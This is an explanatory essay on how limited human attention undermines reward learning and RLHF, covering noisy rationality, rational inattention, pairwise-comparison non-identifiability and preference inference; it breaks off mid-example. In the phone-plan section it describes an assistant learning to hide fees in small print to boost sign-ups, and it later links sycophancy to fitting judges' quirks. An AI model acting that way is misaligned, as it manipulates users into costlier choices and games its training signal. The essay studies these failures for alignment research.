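# Aligning AI with people whose attention is limited

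## The human models behind alignment, and what limited attention means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve want. Nobody can write all of that down in advance, so developers have systems learn it from what people do. They usually use reward learning, in which the system estimates a numerical score for outcomes, called the reward, from human choices, ratings or demonstrations. Developers then train the system to raise that score. But a choice alone does not show what a person values. A diner who orders the soup may love soup, or may not have seen the other side of the menu. To infer the diner's taste from the order, a system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values and beliefs produce the choices it observes. The usual human model assumes that people weigh everything relevant and err only at random. It does not fit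 people with limited attention, who take in only some of the facts or options that bear on a choice.

People shape AI systems in four roles. A demonstrator performs a task while the system records it. A judge compares outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, uses these comparisons. An overseer supervises a system as it acts, and approves the action, corrects it or switches the system off. A user gives instructions, accepts or ignores suggestions, and buys things.

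Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one method covers all of these. The learner lists the options the person was choosing from, then maps each option to something the system could do. For example, an overseer can press a robot's off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the robot carrying on. A press is therefore evidence that standing still was better. The method also treats an unpressed switch as evidence in favour of the robot's plan, even if the overseer didn't press it because she was looking at her phone.

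The other roles involve similar unstated assumptions. For a demonstration, the option set is every path the person could have taken, so a driver who takes a longer route counts as having rejected the short cut, whether or not she knew about it. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water". The recipe sensibly rules this out because someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, which works if the person had that other instruction in mind. A judge can at least see both options on the screen, though perhaps not everything that matters about them. Jeon and colleagues warned that unobserved option sets may be wrong, and that a robot with a misspecified human model (one that does not match the person) might infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

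### Noisy rationality

The second half of the recipe is a rule for how people choose among the options. The standard rule is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

Here U(a) is the value of option a to the person, and P(a) is the probability that she chooses it. Dividing by the sum of exp(β U) over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she chooses better options. At β = 0 she picks uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches one.

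With two options, a and b, the formula reduces to

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β (U(a) − U(b))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0 gives an even split, a difference of 1 gives 73% to 27%, and a difference of 4 gives 98% to 2%. Reward learning uses the formula in reverse, to find rewards that would make the observed choices likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β as well requires a calibration reward, meaning some choices whose rewards the learner already knows. Choices depend only on the product of β and U, so the learner can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*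 (2026), standard approaches still use a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

The formula is popular for decent reasons. Jeon and colleagues derived it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices on average fall within some margin of the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a derivation in which a person must spend energy to find out which choice is best, so noisy rationality is already a model of limited minds, though a thin one. The paper still calls for richer models. A single β can describe how often people make mistakes but not what they overlooked.

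### From bounded rationality to attention

The richer models go back to the economist Herbert Simon. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory, whose "economic man" knows his options and can compute which is best, with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage. The result came to be called bounded rationality, which means deciding reasonably with limited information, time, memory and computation. In chess, one of his examples, sixteen moves in the middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but Simon estimated from two positions that a player who looks only for clearly won positions could get by examining fewer than 100 of them.

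Simon anticipated most of the later work on attention in three remarks in that article. He distinguished the options open to a person from the smaller set the person "considers" or "perceives". He pointed out that when gathering information uses resources, how much to gather becomes part of the decision. He also allowed that people may deliberately simplify their model of a situation until they can compute with it.

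*The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) defines attention as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource to some information-processing tasks at the expense of others. It adds that most of this allocation happens automatically, often without awareness. This is in slight tension with resource rationality, the view that many apparent errors are good uses of limited mental resources. The two are compatible if habit and perception have settled on good allocations without deliberation. Two of the three formal models below rely on that assumption, which needs to be checked case by case.

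### Three formal pictures of limited attention

**Rational inattention** makes Simon's second remark precise. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, let a person's actions depend on what she observes only through a channel of finite capacity, like a telegraph line that carries so many bits and no more. The later and now more common version puts a price on information in place of the cap. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set it out, the person picks the way of choosing that maximises

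expected utility − λ × I

where I is the mutual information between her action and the true state of the world, roughly how much uncertainty she has removed, and λ is the price per unit. She may learn anything, in any detail, and pays for what she learns.

The solution closely resembles noisy rationality. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that such a person chooses option i with probability proportional to exp((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ), where vᵢ is the option's true value and αᵢ is a bonus for options that looked promising before she investigated. If all the options look alike beforehand, the bonuses cancel and the formula reduces to noisy rationality, with β equal to 1/λ. This supports the standard model, but it also changes what β means. β now reflects how hard it was to find out the truth in that situation, so a clearer page would raise it.

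Choice frequencies in one setting may not show whether people are rationally inattentive or add random noise to their valuations. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for a given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can match a broad class of random-noise models. The predictions differ when the setting changes. Adding a new option can make a rationally inattentive person more likely to choose one of the old ones, which Matějka and McKay point out can never happen in a random-noise model of that kind.

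**Consideration sets** formalise the first remark. A person facing the options S notices a subset, Γ(S), and chooses the best option in it. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. Her favourite item may be on the second page, so her choice does not show that she prefers it to everything available. They impose one condition, that removing an option she had not noticed leaves the set she notices unchanged. This holds both for someone who rationally chose what to inspect and for someone who has no idea that the other options exist, so the model does not assume that people allocate their attention well. It differs from rational inattention in that a person can overlook an option entirely, rather than knowing every option but being unsure what each is like.

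**Planning with a simplified picture** takes up Simon's third remark. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) describes a situation as a collection of cause-and-effect relationships, only some of which a person keeps in their mental picture. In one example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across the living room. Her picture includes the table moving but not what happens when she backs into the couch, so she trips while carrying out a plan that works in the picture. The value of a simplified picture is therefore the utility of the resulting plan in the real situation, minus a penalty for each relationship the picture contains.

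To test this, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted which ones they would report. Another experiment asked people to recall where obstacles had been, using mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but very important for planning. When the researchers fitted their model and ten rival predictors together to the answers, removing their model worsened the fit more than removing any of the others. Memory is an indirect measure of attention, and mazes are simpler than real life. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find the best simplification, since finding it seems to require knowing what it leaves out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to the reverse problem of inferring what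 a person attended to from their behaviour.

### Two phone plans

Suppose a user must choose between two phone plans that differ only in price. Plan X costs $10 plus a $6 fee in the small print, $16 in all. Plan Y costs $14. Let β be 1 per dollar.

An attentive user sees that Y is $2 cheaper and picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 88%. A user who misses the fee compares $10 with $14 and picks Y with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), about 2%. Both users want the same thing, and the second would also put Y $2 ahead if she took in everything relevant. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) uses the term "deliberative reward" for the value a person would assign if they took in everything relevant.

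Suppose an assistant learns from many users who miss the fee, using a human model that assumes full attention. The assistant has the complete price list. It observes that 98% of users choose X, which means log odds of 4, and infers that X is worth $4 more to them than Y, net of price. Since X costs $2 more, it concludes that they value something else about X at $6. The assistant has mistaken the $6 fee they missed for a preference for X. Data from a thousand more users would make the assistant more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

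Assuming that people are noisier would make the assistant's error worse. With β at 0.5, the same log odds imply that X is worth $8 more than Y. Y is actually worth $2 more, so the error grows from $6 to $10. A more careful approach is to learn β from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is especially harmful, and that noisy rationality with a learned β can approximate many systematic biases. Here, if the assistant had calibration data and knew that Y was $2 better, the best-fitting β (which cannot be negative) would be zero, and the assistant would discard the choices as pure noise. That is much safer than believing them, but it would not show that a fee caused the problem. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do when their rewards are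 known, it cannot recover the rewards from what they do.

The assistant now has three options. One is to recommend X, which follows directly from the mistaken inference and costs a user who takes the advice $2.

If the assistant also lays out the offers and its training rewards sign-ups for X, it can learn to hide fees. Users choose X 12% of the time when the headline shows the full $16, but 98% of the time when $6 of it is in the small print. The assistant can learn to do this without any concept of deception, just by trying both layouts and keeping the one that gets more sign-ups.

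Alternatively, the assistant can mention the fee. That one line of text raises Y from 2% to 88% and saves these users about $1.73 each on average. Under a full-attention model, the user has already read the small print, so the line only takes up her time. The assistant has a reason to mention the fee only if its human model allows for the possibility that she missed it.

Missing the fee isn't necessarily careless, either. Suppose the user knows the headline prices and suspects that X carries a hidden $6 fee with some probability p. Suppose also that information costs her $1 per nat (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats), which corresponds to β = 1. By Maćkowiak and colleagues' optimality condition, she should skip the small print and always take X if p is below about 13%. If p is 30%, she should look, but not very closely, so she picks Y about 64% of the time when there is a fee. Her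 chance of catching the fee therefore depends on how strongly the page made her suspect one.

Under noisy rationality, errors are random, so people still choose the better option more often than not, and enough choices will show which one it is. Missed facts instead push every choice the same way, and the direction depends on the presentation, such as which plan comes first, what the headline includes and how official the page looks. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe some attention as an involuntary response to how a thing looks. Xing notes that judges of chatbot answers attend to what is easy to check, such as length, fluency, format and confidence, and can miss what takes careful thought. An even split between two answers may therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see, and comparisons alone are generally not enough to tell which.

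In most of the four roles, the AI system produces at least part of the presentation. A chatbot writes the answers that the judge reads. An agent that asks for permission often writes the description of the action for the overseer to approve, and a shopping assistant puts the plans in order. The demonstrator is the main exception, because what a driver notices while a car records her driving depends mostly on the road.

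## What comparisons reveal when the judge's attention is limited

Xing builds a theory of pairwise comparisons around the ambiguity of an even split. For a judge choosing between two answers, it assumes

log odds of choosing the first = η + βΔ

Δ is the first answer's deliberative reward minus the second's. The attention multiplier, β, is zero or greater and determines how strongly this difference affects the judge's choice. It plays the same role as the rationality parameter in noisy rationality, except that each comparison has its own β. The default, η, is a pull towards one answer that doesn't grow with Δ, for example because that answer appears first or sounds confident. If there is no default and β is the same for every comparison, the equation reduces to noisy rationality.

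Judges split evenly when η + βΔ is zero. Without a default (η = 0), this happens either because the answers are equally good (Δ = 0), which Xing calls "hard because close", or because judges don't detect the difference (β = 0), which Xing calls "hard because hidden". For example, two summaries of a contract might be equally accurate, or one might leave out a penalty clause that no judge had time to look for. In both cases, a standard reward model gives the two summaries nearly equal scores. With a default, judges can also split evenly because the worse answer looks just good enough to cancel out the better one's advantage.

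### When a single reward fits

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that a judge prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. These differences cancel around any loop of comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A), so if a reward explains the data, the log odds around every loop add up to zero. Xing also proves that if every loop adds up to zero, some reward explains the data. The learner can set one answer's reward to zero and find the others by adding log odds along any path of comparisons, since every path between two answers gives the same result.

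Attention that is equal across all pairs passes this test because it only stretches or shrinks all the heights together, but attention that varies from pair to pair generally fails.

A learned reward can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a shopping site sells many phone plans, each with its own hidden fee, and users miss all the fees. Their choices follow the headline prices, so every loop adds up to zero, and the learner recovers a preference for low headline prices. In Xing's terms, the defaults have the same structure as a reward, so the fitted reward absorbs them.

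### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three answers with true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and no defaults. Suppose they are solutions to a physics problem. A is correct but uses an unusual method. B and C both use the textbook method, but B makes a small slip and C makes a serious mistake. A judge who sees B beside C can compare them line by line and find the mistake quickly. Comparing either with A requires her to follow two different arguments, so she attends less well to the difference.

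| Comparison | True difference | Attention multiplier | Judges who pick the better answer | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.41 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.20 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.03 | 88% | 75% |

In every comparison, the majority picks the better option. But if a single reward explained the first and last rows, A would beat C about 92% of the time, and it wins only 60%. The learner's best fit is therefore a compromise that ranks B first, with a reward of about 1.1 for B, about 1.0 for A and zero for C.

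The learner adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted total wins across all opponents match its actual total. A higher reward raises an answer's predicted wins against every opponent, so when every pair is compared equally often, the rewards rank answers by their total win shares. B ranks first, with 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 to A's 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, because its one easy comparison produced a lopsided result.

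This ranking method is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the rule still describes the fit when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the judge but is missing from the learner's data. They count irrational decisions as hidden context, and the definition also covers what a judge failed to notice.

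The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If judges compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the fit puts A back in first place, at about 1.1 to 1.0, even though nobody's values or attention have changed. Adding a second answer almost identical to C helps B instead, because B easily beats both, and its lead in total win shares grows from 0.08 to 0.36. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common when a language model generates the candidates.

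The next stage of training can magnify even a small lead of about 0.1. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(strength × reward), where the strength sets how far the system can move from its starting behaviour. At a strength of 20, training boosts B roughly ten times as much as A. This problem would be hard to detect from the quality of the fit, because the best single reward loses only about 0.06 bits per comparison relative to the actual choice frequencies.

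According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This would fix the example, because it ranks answers by how many majorities they win, and A comes first with two. But each pair needs enough judges to get the majority right. If 60% of judges prefer the better answer, a majority of five picks it only 68% of the time. And if a default outweighs the difference that judges notice, even the majority of all judges is wrong.

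### Why more labels do not separate the causes

For each pair, the labels reveal one number, the log odds. The theory has three unknowns. A 60–40 split has log odds of about 0.41, and each row of this table explains it equally well:

| What might be going on | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is slightly better and judges see it | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| The first answer is much better and judges mostly miss it | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
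| The answers are equally good but the first looks better | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| The first answer is worse but looks much better | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The same trick works on a whole dataset. Xing starts with any reward, even the true one reversed, and any attention multipliers, then fits the data perfectly by setting each pair's default to the observed log odds minus βΔ.

More labels give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but all four rows still fit it. A larger reward model may better predict how judges would choose between answers they haven't seen, but it still predicts only the sum η + βΔ. A Bayesian learner can start with a prior belief that, say, large defaults are rare, but then which row it favors depends only on that prior, no matter how many labels it gets.

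If defaults could be ruled out, the majority on each pair would favour the better answer. The three physics solutions would then be ranked correctly, although the sizes of the differences would remain unknown. An even split would still be compatible with any difference in either direction. Developers can reduce defaults based on position by showing the answers in random order, but this doesn't remove the effect of a confident tone or a tidy layout, which is part of the answer itself.

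Other restrictions help only if they match how attention varies. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a baseline model that gives each judge a single level of precision for all her comparisons. The learner estimates these precisions together with the scores, and gives less weight to judges whose choices look random. This is sensible if some judges are careful and others careless. But if every judge misses the same penalty clause, none of them looks careless, and the learner gives the two summaries similar scores.

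Pooling labels from people with different values creates a similar problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that a learner cannot identify the different types of annotator from pairwise labels, and needs rankings of three or more responses to do so. Xing's result likewise covers only comparison labels that the learner passively receives. More general impossibility results apply to other kinds of behaviour.

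### The cost of low attention

Suppose the learner somehow knows β and knows there is no default. Learning from inattentive judges is then possible but expensive. Xing considers the simplest question a learner could ask, which of two answers is better, and proves that it needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

Here n is the number of independent labels and δ is the size of the difference in deliberative reward. The learner is given δ but not which answer has the higher deliberative reward. The highest acceptable probability of a wrong conclusion is α, which must be below one half.

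With δ = 1 and α = 5%, the bound is 3.24 at β = 1, so the learner needs at least four labels. At β = 0.1, it needs at least 324. Because β is squared in the bound, a tenfold drop in attention raises the minimum about a hundredfold. Practical methods need more labels than the minimum. A simple majority vote takes 11 labels to reach 95% accuracy at β = 1 and about 1,100 at β = 0.1. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

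Developers can waste money by collecting extra labels on pairs that split 50–50, because some of those pairs split evenly only because nobody can see the difference. The standard model treats a label as most informative when the choice is close to even, but labels on these pairs carry almost no information about which answer is better. Ten labels at β = 1 carry roughly as much information as a thousand at β = 0.1. Xing also bounds the performance of learners that use earlier answers to choose each new comparison. The total information that judges took in limits these learners, so clever selection helps only if it finds or creates comparisons that people attend to.

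### Human judgment as a channel of limited capacity

Under Xing's formula, a developer can improve accuracy by collecting more labels, but Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a lower bound on error that does not depend on the size of the dataset. In Cao's model, a person first forms a judgment about what she wants, then expresses that judgment as feedback. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can carry about what she wants, and the feedback can carry no more than the stage with the smaller capacity allows.

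Suppose that she might want any of M different things, all equally likely, and that acting on the wrong one costs at least L. If the capacity is C, then

average loss ≥ L × [1 − (C + log 2) / log M]

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For example, an assistant receives one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which carries at most one bit, about a request that could mean 1,024 different things (ten bits). Its average loss is at least 80% of L. The floor disappears only when the feedback can carry nine bits, and each doubling of M raises that requirement by one bit.

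The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula because the assistant acts on one piece of feedback for each thing the person wants. More examples teach it to interpret a thumbs-up better, but they don't add information to the thumbs-up itself. If the person's wishes stay the same, she can answer twenty questions about them, and the twenty answers together count as the feedback. Their combined capacity can be much larger than that of a single answer. Cao's floor is therefore a serious limit for an assistant that gets one quick reaction to each new request, and a weaker one for a developer studying stable values. It is consistent with Xing's bound, where the learner collects repeated labels about a single fixed difference.

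The proof also assumes that no single action satisfies two of the M possible wishes well. If an assistant can find a decent compromise, the bound doesn't apply in this form. Capacity also depends on which wishes are possible and how likely each is, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse the number everywhere.

Cao also derives a ceiling from a standard result that bounds a system's loss on new cases by its training loss plus a penalty for complexity. The same capacity limits this penalty, at least on average and if each judgment is independent of the ones before it, which isn't true of a judge who tires over an afternoon. The ceiling is loose because, however much data there is, capacity adds about √(C/2) to the training loss, with C in nats. At two nats, or about three bits, that term equals the largest possible loss of 1. More capacity therefore loosens this estimate of the ceiling,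 even though it lowers the floor.

The floor and ceiling apply to the same loss only under stronger conditions. The training data must come from the same mixture of M wishes, and the training loss must equal the true loss the developer would expect given the feedback. To calculate that expectation, the developer must already have a correct human model, one that describes how feedback relates to what people want. Xing's results suggest that the developer won't get such a model from comparison labels.

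Cao suggests that once a system has extracted all the useful information from feedback, further training fits it to the judges' quirks, which may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. This mechanism is plausible, but Cao did not measure anyone's capacity and leaves that to future work, so the bounds do not yet show how close any real system is to the limit.

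### How far rational inattention supports Xing's equation

Xing's equation has the same form as Matějka and McKay's formula for rational inattention. β is again one over the price of information, and the default comes from their bonus for options that looked promising beforehand. But Xing describes the equation as motivated by rational inattention rather than derived from it, and the two differ in several ways.

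The match is exact only when the facts are fixed and the judge might still choose either answer. The formula does not apply to the phone user who thinks a hidden fee is so unlikely that she always takes Plan X, because her log odds are infinite. The log odds of a group's choices can also differ from the average of its members' log odds. If half the judges choose with log odds of 4 and half with log odds of 0, the average is 2, but the group picks the better answer 74% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 1.

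In rational inattention, the default also depends on what the judge expected beforehand and on how much effort it takes to process information. Xing lets the default vary freely so that it can include effects of order and format. This is realistic, but it also makes the ambiguity easier to prove, because three free parameters can always fit one number. A tested theory of how defaults and attention vary together would rule out some explanations.

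The phone plans raise another difficulty. Plan Y was $2 better overall, but users who saw only the headline prices chose it with log odds of −4. No attention multiplier can turn +2 into −4, because multipliers are never negative, so the equation needs a default of −4 if β is zero, or −6 if β is one. When people notice some features and miss others, part of the effect of limited attention therefore ends up in η. A default in this theory can be a habit, a bias, or an accurate judgment of the visible part of the comparison.

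None of these gaps affects the proofs, which start from the equation and hold regardless of why β varies. The cause could be poor eyesight or lack of expertise rather than a rational decision to save effort, so finding the predicted patterns in real data would not show that limited attention caused them.

### Preference models that allow cycles

When no single reward can fit the comparisons, a model can represent each answer by a list of numbers instead of a single score, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Their General Preference Model uses both answers' lists to compute the log odds that one is preferred to the other, with a formula whose sign flips when the answers swap places. With long enough lists, it can reproduce any set of pairwise log odds, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On a test made of cyclic preferences,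 it was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that for any fixed length of list, there are cycles for which this model cannot also represent an answer that beats every member. Their model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part, and they report that it is slightly more accurate than both earlier models.

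A developer who gives up on a single reward also needs another way to choose the system's answers. One method is Nash learning from human feedback, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as a game between two players. Each player chooses an answer, or a mixture of answers, and tries to have judges prefer it to the other player's. If one answer beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the only equilibrium is for both players always to give that answer. In Xing's example this is A, so a cyclic model combined with Nash learning avoids the reversal.

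*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that some reward agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The majorities in that example contain no cycle, and the true values 2, 1 and 0 agree with all of them. Bradley–Terry learning misses these values because it also tries to match the percentages, which no Bradley–Terry reward can fit exactly.

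Separating a ranking from a cyclic remainder can bring the error back, however. Huang and colleagues base their model on a decomposition in which the cyclic part averages to zero across opponents. With the three answers weighted equally, this decomposition gives B a score of 0.54, A 0.27 and C −0.81. The cyclic part then corrects the comparison between A and B. But the method treats the ranking as the stable part of people's preferences and trains on it first, and in this example the ranking wrongly puts B on top.

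Cyclic models help even less with differences that nobody notices. If judges split evenly between two options because a flaw in one is hidden, a model that fits the data perfectly will also predict an even split. The two phone plans can't form a cycle, and any accurate model will predict that users choose X 98% of the time.

Defaults can also create cycles that reflect no one's considered preferences. Suppose C is written so confidently that it beats A by 60–40, while the other two results stay the same. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Nash solution is to give users A about 66% of the time and B and C about 17% each. This is better than the Bradley–Terry ranking, which still puts B first. But about one user in six still gets the answer with the serious mistake, even though every judge would prefer A after taking in everything relevant.

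Cycles in real data have several possible causes. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* points out that three people with different but consistent preferences can produce a cycle when they vote. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. This could reflect what people value or only what each pairing makes them notice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing found more cyclic structure than chance would produce, but acknowledged that pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused it. A cyclic preference model fits all these cycles equally well, whatever their cause, and treats each one as something people want.

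## Whether values can be told apart from cognitive limits

Xing's non-identification result covers comparison labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even observing everything a person does is not enough, on its own, to infer what she wants. They imagine a system that starts with a complete and correct list of what she does in every situation. The system can predict her perfectly and has nothing left to observe, but it still can't work out her preferences.

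In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a planner turns a person's reward into her behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and blind spots. The system sees only the behaviour and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Any reward will fit, because one possible planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it has an unpleasant consequence, which they take from earlier work on corrupted rewards. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward that fits all her behaviour and under which the system's regret (the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one) is at least half the largest possible.

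### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Machine learning researchers usually get around results of this kind by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. The person might want nothing and have a planner that just lists what she does. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does in every situation. Or she might hate exactly what she does and always choose the option she likes least. Each takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because running any planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour.

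Every sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an opposite of about the same length. A minus sign in front of the reward reverses what the person wants, and a second one inside the planner, which turns the reward into actions, leaves her behavior unchanged. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore can't separate a mother who wants her children to thrive from one who wants them to suffer and gets every decision backwards.

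These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would recognise as right is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this partly by pointing to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to contain thousands of such details. The conjecture is plausible, but the opposite explanations are a problem even if it is false.

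Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex removes the three absurd explanations, but it still allows mixtures of them, and an opposite explanation is as evenly balanced as the original.

People nevertheless routinely infer what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about what others value and what counts as roughly rational. For example, people rarely suspect a mother of wanting her children to suffer. In practice, it is harder to tell values from cognitive limits when both are ordinary explanations for what someone did.

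### Not caring and not noticing

The user who picks Plan X, with its $6 fee in the small print, may not have noticed the fee. She may also have noticed it and not minded, perhaps because her employer refunds fees. Let w be how much she minds a dollar of fee compared with a dollar of headline price, and let a be the share of the fee she takes into account. With β at 1 per dollar, the log odds that she picks Plan Y are

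6aw − 4

If either a (how much of the fee she takes in) or w (how much she minds it) is zero, she picks Y about 2% of the time. If their product is one half, she picks Y 27% of the time, whether she takes in half the fee and minds it fully or takes in the whole fee and minds it half as much. Her choices therefore reveal only the product, but the right recommendation depends only on w. It is X for the user with the refund and Y for the user who missed the fee.

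In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, two explanations of the same choice differ in what the person attends to as well as what she wants. Alice calls with a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, although Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have gone by the odds on the cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have gone by his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, yet Alice is rational under both explanations. Looking inside her head at how she decided might show which is right. So might watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting that also requires assumptions.

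Suppose a system watches the phone user under both layouts. She usually picks Y when the headline includes the fee and X when the small print hides it. Her choices fit two explanations equally well. The obvious one is that she misses small print, and the other is that she prefers Y when the fee is in large type and X when it is in small type. To rule out the second, the system has to assume that people don't value type sizes. This modest assumption is very useful because it implies that at least one layout misled her. It doesn't identify which one, since she might also give too much weight to a fee in the headline.

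### What a changed menu reveals

Economists who study limited attention face a similar difficulty. If a person may have noticed only the option she chose, her choices fit any preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. So if removing an option she didn't choose changes her choice, she must have noticed it, and she prefers what she originally chose to that option.

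For example, a shopper picks X from plans X, Y and Z. The shop withdraws Z, and she now picks Y. No fixed ranking can explain this if she sees every plan. If her attention is limited, the switch shows that she had noticed Z and prefers X to Z, but not whether she prefers X or Y. Y may be her favourite, but the first screen shows only two plans and Y was on the next screen until Z was withdrawn. Or X may be her favourite, but she found it only through Z, which is from the same company.

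Then the shop brings Z back and withdraws Y, and she picks Z. By the same argument, she had noticed Y on the full list and prefers X to Y. So X is her favourite, even though she didn't choose it either time the shop offered only two plans. This could happen if she opens the comparison table only when there are three or more plans, and otherwise takes whatever the shop recommends. A reward model trained on the two pairs would rank X last.

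This method learns from inconsistent choices, so it learns nothing from a shopper who always picks plan X when it is listed. X may be her favourite or the only plan she notices. The method also needs at least three options, so it can't use pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, found that the standard model recovered no preferences for 63% of the people in their experimental data. When they also assumed that everyone considers at least two options, they recovered some preferences for every person, and about a third of the preferences that full attention would have revealed. In the phone example, this assumption means that once the shop withdraws Z, the shopper must have considered both X and Y, so she prefers Y. But if she also picks Z over X, the assumption leads to a contradiction, because she would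 have to prefer X to Z and Z to X.

The original condition can fail too, especially on pages that software arranges. If the shop re-sorts its list whenever it withdraws a plan, the new order may change her choice even if she never noticed the missing plan. A reversal also doesn't prove that limited attention caused it. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) showed that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of the limited-attention model.

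### Varying the facts and the stakes

Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive. The test in Caplin and Dean (2015), *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, uses richer data. The observer must know the facts on each occasion, even though the person choosing may not, and must record how often that person picks each option under each set of facts. The observer also needs to see the person choose in at least two settings with different stakes, but doesn't need to see what the person looked at.

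Suppose Plan X has the hidden fee half the time, and the user knows this. Plan Y is $2 cheaper than X when the fee applies and $4 more expensive when it doesn't. She also buys plans for an office with ten lines, which multiplies both differences by ten.

| How often she picks Y | X has a fee | X has no fee |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 70% | 10% |
| Ten lines | 95% | 2% |

One of the test's two conditions, "no improving action switches", requires each choice to be sensible given what she had learned. The observer takes all the occasions when she picked Y and checks that X would not have been better on average. She meets this condition for one line. When she picked Y, there was a fee 87.5% of the time, and Y saved her $1.25 on average. When she picked X, there was a fee only 25% of the time, and X saved her $2.50.

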